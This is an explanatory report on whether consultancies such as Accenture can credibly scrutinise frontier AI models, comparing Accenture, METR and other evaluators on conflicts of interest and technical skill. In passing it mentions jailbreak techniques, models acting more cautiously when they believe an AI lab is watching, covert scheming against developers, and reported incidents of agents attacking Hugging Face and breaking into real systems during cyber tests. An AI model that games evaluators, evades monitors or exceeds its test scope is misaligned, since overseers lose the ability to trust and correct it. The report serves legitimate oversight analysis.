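# Can consultancies and implementation firms provide credible independent scrutiny of frontier AI models?

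## What is independent scrutiny of a frontier model, and who performs it?

Independent scrutiny of a frontier AI model means that people outside the company that built it examine the model, its safeguards or the company. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra today. Developers test these models themselves before release. They also invite outsiders to test them, and until 2026 most of those outsiders came from small research organisations. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, picked a very different outsider in Accenture, a consultancy that also installs Claude for its clients. Whether such a firm can credibly check a developer depends a good deal on what the check involves.

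### What the words mean

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual form, in which the evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what models can do in biology, evaluated Astra before OpenAI released it to the public.

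Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. A red-teamer might wear down the model's limits over a long conversation, or ask about a chemical using an alternative notation that its refusal training may have missed. Both techniques appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

An alignment assessment examines whether a model pursues what its developer intends, including when it seems unobserved. An experiment by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, illustrates the work. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model believed it was talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the model tended to answer more cautiously when it believed it was talking to an employee of an AI lab. This matters to assessors because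 a model that recognises its examiner may behave better during the assessment than it will with the public.

An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the auditor gathers. For example, if a developer reports that its model fell just below the company's own danger threshold for autonomous AI research, an auditor can re-run those tests to see whether they give the same result. The Frontier Model Forum calls this replication testing and notes that it often finds coding errors in the original test or scores that shift with small changes in wording.

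Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, provided by someone other than the party making it, and it is what readers hope to get from an audit. Suppose a developer says its model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. Readers gain some assurance if an outside biologist has reviewed the tests and the reasoning and is willing to endorse the conclusion publicly.

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with continuing access meant to resemble an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company expects these evaluators to watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture acquired and that already tests models for other AI labs, is to lead this work at Anthropic. People use "embedded" loosely, though. Transluce's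 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises, starting in December 2026, and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Model, safeguards and conduct

An outsider may examine what the model can do and tends to do, or the safeguards around it, such as refusal training, filters and the monitors that watch an AI agent's actions. Apollo Research, which specializes in models that scheme against their developers, will examine both for OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will assess whether selected models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it.

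The company's conduct is a separate subject of scrutiny, including whether it ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. Anthropic says an embedded evaluator's jobs include verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants such evaluators to confirm that a developer that promised to slow down has done so.

Scrutinizing a model requires different evidence from scrutinizing the company that developed it. A benchmark score can't reveal that a company skipped a test. Finding that out requires reading internal records and questioning the people who made the decision, which is much closer to the usual work of accountants and management consultants than probing a neural network is. So a firm might be decent at judging a developer but poor at judging its model, or the reverse.

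In practice the questions overlap. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If Apollo is right, even someone who cares only about the model has to look at how the company trains it.

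### Why developers ask for it

Developers have mostly commissioned outside tests voluntarily, rather than because of a general legal duty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, has explained their reasons at length.

One reason for outside scrutiny is to check tests the developer has already done. The outsider can re-run the tests, review the method (for example, whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology), or review the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. The forum acknowledges that a review of method will miss errors that appear only when the test runs, and that a review of documents covers the safeguards as designed, which may differ from how they operate.

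A developer may instead want robustness, meaning that the outsider uses its own methods to test whether the safety conclusion holds. Examples include red-teaming and open-ended studies in which the assessor picks the tests. Several parties reaching the same conclusion by different methods is better evidence than one party reaching it twice. The forum concedes that the quality of outside methods varies, that people with both testing skill and subject knowledge are scarce, and that the worst attacks may surface only after release.

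Another type is supplementation, in which a developer hires outside help because it lacks specialists, such as biologists or penetration testers, or is temporarily short of staff. The forum says this work is less about evaluating claims than about designing tests for the developer's internal use.

Supplementary testing is useful, but it is hard to see it as scrutiny. Nobody outside the company needs to trust a supplementary tester, so it doesn't matter who else that tester works for. When the task is confirmation, the tester's other interests matter a great deal. The term "third-party assessment" covers both, and a task's name doesn't establish which one a firm is doing. Red-teaming by Faculty, for example, could be either. ITPro reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's training runs mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers,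 although it will also publish its findings. That sounds closer to supplementation, even though OpenAI announced it alongside its other independent assessments.

The forum's standard of independence is also modest. It asks for independence of judgement and method, and it allows a developer's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they are separate enough from the team that did the original tests. More than 100 AI researchers asked for much more in a public letter of 18 September 2026, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wanted evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with such developers, and that accept no reward contingent on their findings. A consultancy could easily meet the forum's standard, but it would struggle to meet the letter's if it sells the developer's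 models to its clients.

### Who does it, and what they live on

Evaluators' legal forms need checking because they change and press accounts can be imprecise about them. CNBC (2026) groups Apollo Research with evaluators that mostly operate as non-profits, but Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. CNBC also lists Accenture among "accounting and auditing firms", but Accenture is a consultancy that does not audit accounts, so the licensing and independence rules for financial auditors do not apply to it.

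| Type | Who, and in what legal form | What they live on |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation consultancies | Accenture: company listed in New York; Faculty: a business within Accenture | Fees for advising clients and installing technology, AI included |
| Accounting firms | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC: networks of legally separate member firms | Fees for financial audits, tax work and consulting |
| Commercial specialists | Irregular, Vals AI, Goodfire: private companies; Apollo Research: public benefit corporation | Customers' fees and investors' capital; for Apollo, some philanthropy too |
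| Non-profits | METR, Transluce, Redwood Research | Mainly donations and grants |
| Public institutes | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI): part of a government department; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI): part of a federal agency | Public money |

Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, from roughly 9,000 clients. Evaluation can only be a very small share of that. The firm benefits from AI mostly when its clients adopt it, and it has a practice dedicated to Claude, for which Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained.

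The accounting firms' other business weakens their case as a more independent alternative. Deloitte, whose clients include nearly 90% of the world's 500 largest companies, has a partnership with Anthropic. The firms are also organized as networks. Deloitte's global entity serves no clients, so a promise of independence has to bind whichever member firms do the work. None of the four big accounting firms is among the assessors that OpenAI named in November 2026.

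Commercial specialists are far smaller and have closer ties to the developers. Irregular tests models for security risks. Vals AI builds benchmarks for particular industries; its chief executive told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. Apollo Research, which evaluates models, now also has a product arm that is building tools to monitor AI coding agents. It plans to serve companies at the frontier of agent development first, so the companies Apollo evaluates are natural customers for its products. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission ahead of other considerations, which addresses this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

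Non-profits also depend on AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, and NPR reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But METR needs access to unreleased models, and it uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power involved. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

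Public institutes have the least reason to worry about losing income. Anthropic names both UK AISI and US CAISI among the organisations that have tested its models. Their governments also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members that works on shared testing methods (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). But these institutes answer to ministers, and a government may want its AI industry to prosper.

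### One evaluation, from contract to result

SecureBio's test of Astra is a good case to follow because SecureBio disclosed its working conditions under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce's published terms with OpenAI help fill in the stages this disclosure doesn't cover, though Transluce's work was an embedded pilot, which gives an evaluator more latitude than an ordinary test.

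OpenAI influences outside scrutiny before there is a contract, since it decides whether to invite assessors, which ones to invite, and what they will look at. In September 2026 it also published the four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

The contract also sets how long the evaluators have. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days, whereas under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. A short window leaves some questions unexamined. The answers evaluators do reach can still be correct, but a reader who sees only the results cannot tell which questions were left out.

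OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It will also choose which employees Apollo's assessors can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The developer decides which version of the model and which documents the evaluator gets, and the Frontier Model Forum advises its members to provide only "the minimum information necessary". Transluce may ask for more during its assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

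The developer has the least influence during the testing itself. The evaluator can choose the questions, run them and score the answers, although it often uses the developer's computing power. Even at this stage, SecureBio ended up with four business days instead of five.

The developer then reviews a draft. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. This is reasonable, because people could use a published description of a flaw in a safeguard to get around it until the flaw is fixed. But the delay could also keep bad news from the public until after a launch. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board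 will receive the complete findings.

The public learns the result either from the developer, which may summarise it in a system card (the report that accompanies a new model), or from the evaluator, which may publish it in full on its own website. NPR found that system cards can give scant detail about how evaluators reached their results. In both cases, the developer decides whether to release the model and whom to invite next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators worry their business could "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

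A developer has power over its examiners even when it doesn't pay them. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI still approves the staff, controls the access and reads the report first. The developer has this power because it owns the model. A consultancy's fee and its other business add to that power.

### Why it became pressing in 2026

Few people outside the field cared about independent scrutiny of frontier models until the summer of 2026. That changed after the Hugging Face attack in July and Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for slower development and for evaluators inside the companies to verify it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised similar access. By the end of September six companies had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that includes work with an outside auditor or evaluator. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first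 phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The supply of evaluators had not grown to match the demand. The head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, compared with about 799,000 people at Accenture.

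## How independent is Accenture of Anthropic?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and gave METR as an example. Six days later, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first such evaluator. Accenture installed Claude for clients and had agreed to give Claude's programming tool to tens of thousands of its own developers.

### From pledge to engagement

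In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting a team of embedded evaluators. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the processes that train them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Anthropic made the commitment alone, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

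He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank doesn't pick its supervisors and can't dismiss them if it dislikes their conclusions. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The same is true of Accenture and any other evaluator that Anthropic invites in.

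On 18 September Anthropic gave Accenture's Faculty business the lead on evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The list doesn't include checking a company's commitments, which Anthropic mentions only when describing what embedded evaluators in general can do. The list isn't exhaustive, so Faculty may end up checking commitments too. Still, the omission is odd, because judging how a company behaves is the part of scrutiny closest to a consultancy's ordinary work.

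Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic justified this by the "importance and urgency" of the work, but maintained that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It had proposed such funding in a June policy document, the Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet. In the meantime, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, and it began talks with METR about a trial that METR would pay for itself.

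The evaluation partnership is not exclusive. Anthropic can bring in more evaluators, and Accenture intends to do similar work for other developers. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Anthropic expects AI labs to use several evaluators at once in the long run.

In the announcement, Anthropic and Accenture also said they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. This is not Accenture's fee, which neither company appears to have disclosed. Anthropic says the money will go into "building capacity in this area", meaning independent evaluation. Accenture describes it more loosely as investment "in AI safety", which could include spending that has little to do with examining Claude. The companies have not firmly promised the money. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, reported that they were "committing" it,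 but both companies wrote "expect", and Accenture's press release carries the usual warning to investors that such statements guarantee nothing.

The public has since learned more about METR's work at Anthropic than about Accenture's. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. It said the company was also working with two other evaluators, Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Neither Anthropic nor Accenture appears to have published comparable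 terms for Accenture's team, or any of its findings. At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, confirmed that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed that legislation provide for them.

### What else Accenture does with Claude

The evaluation work came nine months after a much broader commercial deal. In December 2025 the companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude with its own teams and sales strategy. Anthropic says Accenture sets up such groups only for its most important technology partners. About 30,000 employees are due to be trained on Claude, including engineers who work inside clients' organisations to install it. Accenture is also a big customer, and Amodei called its use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "our largest ever deployment".

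The companies also develop products together. The first is meant for chief information officers and combines Claude Code with Accenture's methods for measuring productivity, redesigning workflows and training staff. Others are for banks and insurers, life sciences, healthcare and the public sector. Anthropic and Accenture agreed to fund a Claude centre inside Accenture where they would design more of these products.

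Anthropic did not disclose in that announcement whether Accenture earns a commission when a client signs up for Claude. TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* reports that Accenture confirmed a three-year term and declined to comment on the finances. If the term began in December 2025, the companies will have to decide on a renewal around the end of 2028, less than halfway through the planned five-year investment in evaluation. An evaluator writing a harsh report on Claude that autumn would probably know about the renewal talks.

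Anthropic has reason to value the partnership too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) argues that installing AI in large organisations is hard, and that both developers need firms like Accenture to grow. OpenAI reached an agreement with Accenture eight days before Anthropic did. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's agreement gives tens of thousands of Accenture staff ChatGPT Enterprise and makes OpenAI one of the firm's primary AI partners. So Accenture has a commercial interest in at least two competing developers, and it hopes to evaluate more than one.

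If Anthropic paid Accenture its entire $1 billion minimum as a fee, which neither company has suggested, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

The Claude business could easily be worth more than the imaginary $200 million evaluation fee. The companies haven't published a figure, so this is a crude estimate. Accenture takes in roughly $88,000 a year for each of its 799,000 people, so 30,000 people would bring in $2.6 billion if they did only Claude work. Most of them surely do plenty of other work, and some may never use Claude for a client. But if Claude work took up just 8% of their time, it would bring in as much as the fee. The fee is therefore probably the smaller part of what Accenture could lose by upsetting Anthropic.

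Anthropic could matter a great deal to the people at Faculty who write the report, even if it matters little to Accenture as a whole. Accenture's announcement gives no separate revenue for Faculty, but even a fraction of $200 million a year would be significant to a specialist business.

### Five threats to an evaluator's judgement

Accountants have long dealt with conflicts like these. The code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants sorts the pressures that can distort a professional's judgement into five "threats". The code doesn't bind Accenture in this engagement, but it works well as a checklist.

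| Threat | What it means | Example from accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest may sway the accountant's judgement | The accountant owns shares in the client |
| Self-review | The accountant must judge work that they or their firm helped to produce | The firm audits accounts that its own staff prepared |
| Advocacy | The accountant promotes the client's position so far that they stop being objective | The firm promotes the client's shares to investors |
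| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic | The auditor's spouse is the client's finance director |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | The client threatens to hire another firm |

A threat arises from a person's situation and can exist even if that person behaves perfectly. The accountant has to ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard, or turn down the work.

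Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic give it a clear self-interest. The code bars an audit firm from having a close business relationship with a client it audits unless the financial interest is immaterial and the relationship is insignificant to both sides. One of the code's examples of such a relationship is an arrangement to combine the firm's services with the client's products and market the package under both names, which fairly describes what Accenture and Anthropic do with Claude Code. An accounting firm with the same ties would almost certainly have to give them up before it could audit Anthropic's accounts.

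Self-review is a smaller problem, at least at first. Accenture didn't train Claude, so Faculty's staff aren't reviewing their own firm's work when they test whether a new model hides its intentions. They might be when they test how Claude behaves inside a bank, because Accenture may have installed it there and decided what it could do. The problem could also grow over time. Accenture describes its evaluators as working "alongside Anthropic's internal teams". If they find a weak safeguard, suggest a repair and then test whether the repair is good enough, they are reviewing their own advice. Helping a developer improve its model is useful, but someone else should probably confirm that the improvement worked.

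Advocacy is harder to dismiss, because Accenture's sales pitch for Claude is partly about safety. In the December announcement, Anthropic told Accenture's customers that the partnership meant "faster deployment with less risk" and that they could use AI "safely with confidence, transparency, and accountability". If Faculty then discovered that Claude was riskier than Anthropic believed, Accenture's evaluators would be contradicting what its sales staff had told clients, and some clients would want to know why they had not heard sooner.

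Embedding gives any evaluator better information, but it also makes them familiar with the people they assess. Evaluators who share an office with those people will make friends there, and they will hear the reasons for each decision from whoever made it. Accenture's particular difficulty is that some of its staff already work with Anthropic's staff on products. A firm can separate product staff from evaluators at lower levels, but Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer. A chief technology officer would normally have views on which technology partners the firm should back, and an interest in those partnerships going well. Accenture's announcement describes no barrier between his two jobs.

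Anthropic could intimidate Accenture by threatening to end the evaluation, let the commercial agreement lapse, or favour another consultancy. It wouldn't have to make the threat explicit, because Accenture's managers can work out for themselves what they might lose by publishing an unfavourable report. But Accenture is better placed than most evaluators to resist such threats, since Anthropic would lose a large customer and an important route to other customers by carrying them out.

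### What the researchers' letter would allow

The researchers' letter, signed by Geoffrey Hinton among others, dates from the day Anthropic announced the partnership. The Straits Times reports that it asked for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". That would rule out any evaluator that a frontier developer owns or governs, that does other significant business with frontier developers, or that accepts rewards tied to its findings.

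Accenture meets the condition on ownership, since it is a listed company that no AI developer controls. It fails the condition on other business. Giving up the Claude practice would probably not be enough to fix this, because the condition covers business with any frontier AI company and Accenture also has an agreement with OpenAI.

Accenture's Claude work seems "significant" even for a company of its size. Accenture treats Anthropic as one of a select group of strategic partners, and the relationship includes Anthropic's largest deployment. Accenture might reply that the work is too small a part of its business to count, but share of revenue is a poor guide here because almost any single partner would account for a tiny share at a firm that large.

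The condition on payment would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture, so long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. Nobody has produced evidence that it does. But Anthropic could reward a favorable report in ways no contract mentions, such as by renewing the commercial partnership sooner. This would affect Accenture much as a bonus would, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from an ordinary business decision.

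Anthropic's own criteria differ from the letter's in an important way. In its October update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture easily passes the financial test, since it would still be an enormous company if it lost all its earnings from Claude. Operational dependence is a closer call because so many of its developers use Claude Code, though the firm also has ChatGPT.

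The two standards give different answers about the same firm. The dependence test is whether the evaluator could survive a break with the developer, while the letter's test is whether it has much to lose from one. The letter's test seems closer to what a reader of the report needs to know, because people will slant a judgement when far less than their survival is at stake. An account manager who wants to hit this year's target has a motive to do so even if the firm would be fine without the account. Dependence still matters, because an evaluator that would collapse without the developer's goodwill is in a worse position than one that would only lose income.

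### The case for Accenture

Accenture's size makes it harder for Anthropic to pressure. It has so many other clients that it could publish a damning report on Claude, lose Anthropic as a partner and carry on, while many specialist evaluators would find it harder to lose a leading developer. But the report will be written by a team at Faculty, under managers with their own budgets and careers. Accenture's diversified income protects them only if its leaders are willing to accept a loss in one part of the business for the sake of a report from another. Accenture could make that willingness credible, for instance by promising that the business group will have no say over the evaluators' pay or promotion.

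Accenture also works for OpenAI. Because it sells two competing models, it has less reason to protect either one, and it can compare how different developers approach safety. If Claude turned out to be dangerous, Accenture could move its clients to ChatGPT. But it still has good reason to favour AI adoption. A finding that all frontier models share a serious flaw would hurt its whole AI business, and this is the kind of finding the public would most want to hear.

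Anthropic justifies its choice of Accenture by arguing that the firm knows how businesses and governments use AI in practice. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, likewise argues that safety requires both technical expertise and an understanding of how people use AI in the real world. That knowledge could be valuable, because a laboratory test may not show what happens when a hospital connects a model to its records and lets hurried staff approve whatever it proposes. But Accenture has this knowledge because it sells and installs the models, which also gives it a conflict of interest. Accenture's installers could instead describe what they see to an evaluator from another organisation, who would then design the tests and draw the conclusions. This could give Anthropic most of the benefit without asking Accenture to evaluate the models.

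Accenture also has a reputation to protect. Its clients rely on its advice about which AI systems to trust, and vouching for a model that later caused a disaster would be very embarrassing. This incentive is probably effective for some risks. If Claude tends to leak confidential files or delete databases, Accenture's clients will suffer directly and ask why Accenture didn't warn them.

For other risks the incentive is much weaker. If someone with no connection to Accenture uses a model to help make a weapon, the victims aren't its clients. Hidden misalignment may go unnoticed for years, and by then it may be impossible to tell whether a more careful evaluator would have caught it. Concern for its reputation makes a firm more careful when outsiders can see its mistakes and trace them back to it. Accenture also cares about its reputation among other developers, because it wants them to hire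 it as an evaluator, and they may prefer a firm that investigates thoroughly but softens its public criticism.

A simpler argument for Accenture is that the field needs more evaluators. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea of embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. METR cannot examine every developer with its present staff, whereas Accenture can hire quickly and has said it plans to spend heavily. This is a decent reason to include Accenture among several evaluators, but a weak one for relying on its claims about Claude when nobody else has checked them.

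### Is METR any more independent?

METR's critics think it has the same problem in a different form. Their complaints are about money and people, and the evidence is better for one than for the other.

Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Sijbrandij Foundation among METR's funders. It also lists organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded research on AI risks. The dispute is about this last group. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

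Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the most detailed version of the charge. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes it without having verified it. Bass says that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, has Anthropic shares that help to fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, and that these in turn support METR. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had donated a holding of up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a non-profit vehicle. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, a 0.8% holding would be worth over $7 billion.

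Moskovitz answered that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denied that the shares had literally gone to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports assets of $10.1 billion and doesn't name Anthropic, but it groups private holdings into broad categories, so the omission is weak evidence about whether Good Ventures holds the shares.

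METR's reply about AI companies and executives doesn't fully answer Bass, because a donor who holds shares in Anthropic is neither. But Bass's argument needs more than a financial link. For the shares to bias METR's work, its staff would have to believe that a harsh report on Anthropic would put their grants at risk. That could happen if the report lowered Anthropic's value so much that the foundation had less to give away, or if the funder wanted to punish METR. Punishment seems unlikely from a philanthropist who pays for research into AI risk in order to find out about it. A drop in the foundation's funds is possible, but one report would have to lower the share price a lot to affect METR's grants. The tie is a real conflict of interest that METR's donors should disclose, but it is much more remote than Accenture's contracts with Anthropic itself.

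The complaint about people is better founded. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and other staff have come from those companies and from Anthropic. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR has also worked out of a research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard for auditors. For example, an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

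Under the code, this is a serious familiarity threat, and it may well be worse at METR than at Accenture. Friends in a small field can share assumptions as well as loyalties. If METR's staff and Anthropic's safety researchers expect AI systems to fail in the same ways, they may overlook the same dangers even when nobody is trying to please the other side. A consultancy that recruits from banks and hospitals would at least be likely to make different mistakes.

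METR faces some of the other threats too. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year, so its embedded team may now have to reconsider conclusions that METR has already endorsed. It still relies on developers for unreleased models and free computing power, so it looks weaker than Accenture on Anthropic's test of operational dependence. Accenture would still have a business if every developer shut it out.

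METR meets the letter's conditions much better than Accenture does. No AI company owns it, and it sells them nothing. Developers give it free computing power, but that can hardly be called commercial business, and no one has shown that they make it depend on METR's findings. METR's income also gives it some freedom that Accenture's evaluators lack. It recently raised roughly $71 million, which it intends to spend on investigating incidents and conducting risk assessments, among other things, and Anthropic cannot cut that budget. If Anthropic revoked METR's access, METR could say so publicly and turn to other work, whereas Faculty's managers would have to explain to the rest of Accenture how they had lost a strategic partner.

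METR has also been more forthcoming than Accenture about its conflicts of interest. Gyges criticized METR using a disclosure that METR itself had made. Accenture's press release on the evaluation work does not mention the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, though it gives the firm's revenue, headcount and number of clients, and quotes two executives on the importance of safety.

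## Do consultancies have the technical skill, and must skill cost independence?

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still miss a dangerous capability if its staff don't know how to look for it. Consultancies have some of the skills evaluation requires, but the rarest are mostly found in other organisations. A consultancy can buy a specialist business, as Accenture did with Faculty. Typical firms compare roughly as follows, though individual teams differ.

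| Task | Skill it needs | Consultancies | Accounting firms | Specialist evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out a model's full capability | Machine-learning engineering, plus knowledge of the danger in question | Mixed | Weak | Strong |
| Testing safeguards | Adversarial testing | Fairly strong | Mixed | Strong |
| Reading long agent transcripts | Knowledge of how agents misbehave, search software, many readers | Mixed | Mixed | Strong, but short of readers |
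| Examining model internals | Research experience with neural networks | Weak | Weak | Strong at a few organisations |
| Checking security controls | Information security | Strong | Strong | Mixed |
| Checking whether a company followed its procedures | Auditing and interviewing | Strong | Strong | Mixed |

### What the tasks involve

To draw out a model's full capability, testers usually build software around it that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again. If they build this software badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. Testers also need to know the subject they are testing. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 in areas as different as long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work in biology, and offensive hacking. A consultancy would probably have to recruit separately for each.

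Newcomers can show their skill more easily in safeguard testing, at least when they succeed, because the developer can repeat a successful attack to confirm it. If a consultancy fails to get past a model's safeguards, readers can't tell whether the safeguards are good or the testers are poor. Consultancies that already test clients' computer security have a head start. One of them, ControlPlane, red-teamed GPT-4o and three other OpenAI systems, according to ControlPlane's *OpenAI*. That page is marketing, so it is better evidence that OpenAI hired the firm than that the firm did the job well. METR's *Featured Research* includes a red-teaming exercise against safeguards that the public never sees, the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

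AI agents leave long records of what they did, and someone has to find the few worrying steps in them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems, and found six. All six involved a test environment supplied by Irregular, the commercial evaluator of security risks. Such cases are hard to spot, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, because they usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of turns, and because monitoring software flags most of what a model does in a test where hacking is the task. A consultancy could supply many people to read the records, but Irregular considers manual reading necessary and not sufficient. Someone also has to test how far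 the monitoring software can be trusted, which METR (2025) made one of its three main lines of research.

Few people can examine a model's internals. Goodfire specialises in this work, but no large consultancy or accounting firm appears to have a public record of doing it on frontier models.

Consultancies and accounting firms are much better qualified to check security and procedures. They routinely check who can open a client's confidential files and whether the records support what managers say. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would still doubt that they could do this alone. He told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and that a role without one can't be audited. This seems too strict for procedural checks, since an accountant can find out that a developer skipped a promised test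 without knowing how to run it. But the accountant couldn't judge whether a completed test was any good.

### Faculty's record

Faculty had experience with frontier models long before Anthropic chose it. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes external red-teaming of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the accompanying acknowledgements list Faculty among the red-teaming organisations.

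The credit is evidence of experience, but it doesn't show what Faculty tested, how long it had, or whether it found anything that others missed. Faculty may have done excellent work that its clients never let it publish. Thin documentation is common in this field. The same system card, for example, mentions that the British and American government institutes tested a version of o1 but omits their results.

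In its first report on Claude, Faculty could state who tested for hidden aims and what similar work they had done before. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, recommends that evaluators describe their expertise and conflicts of interest alongside their findings. Without these details, readers have to judge the team by Accenture's name, which is weak evidence of a skill that Accenture acquired recently.

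### Are the accounting firms ready?

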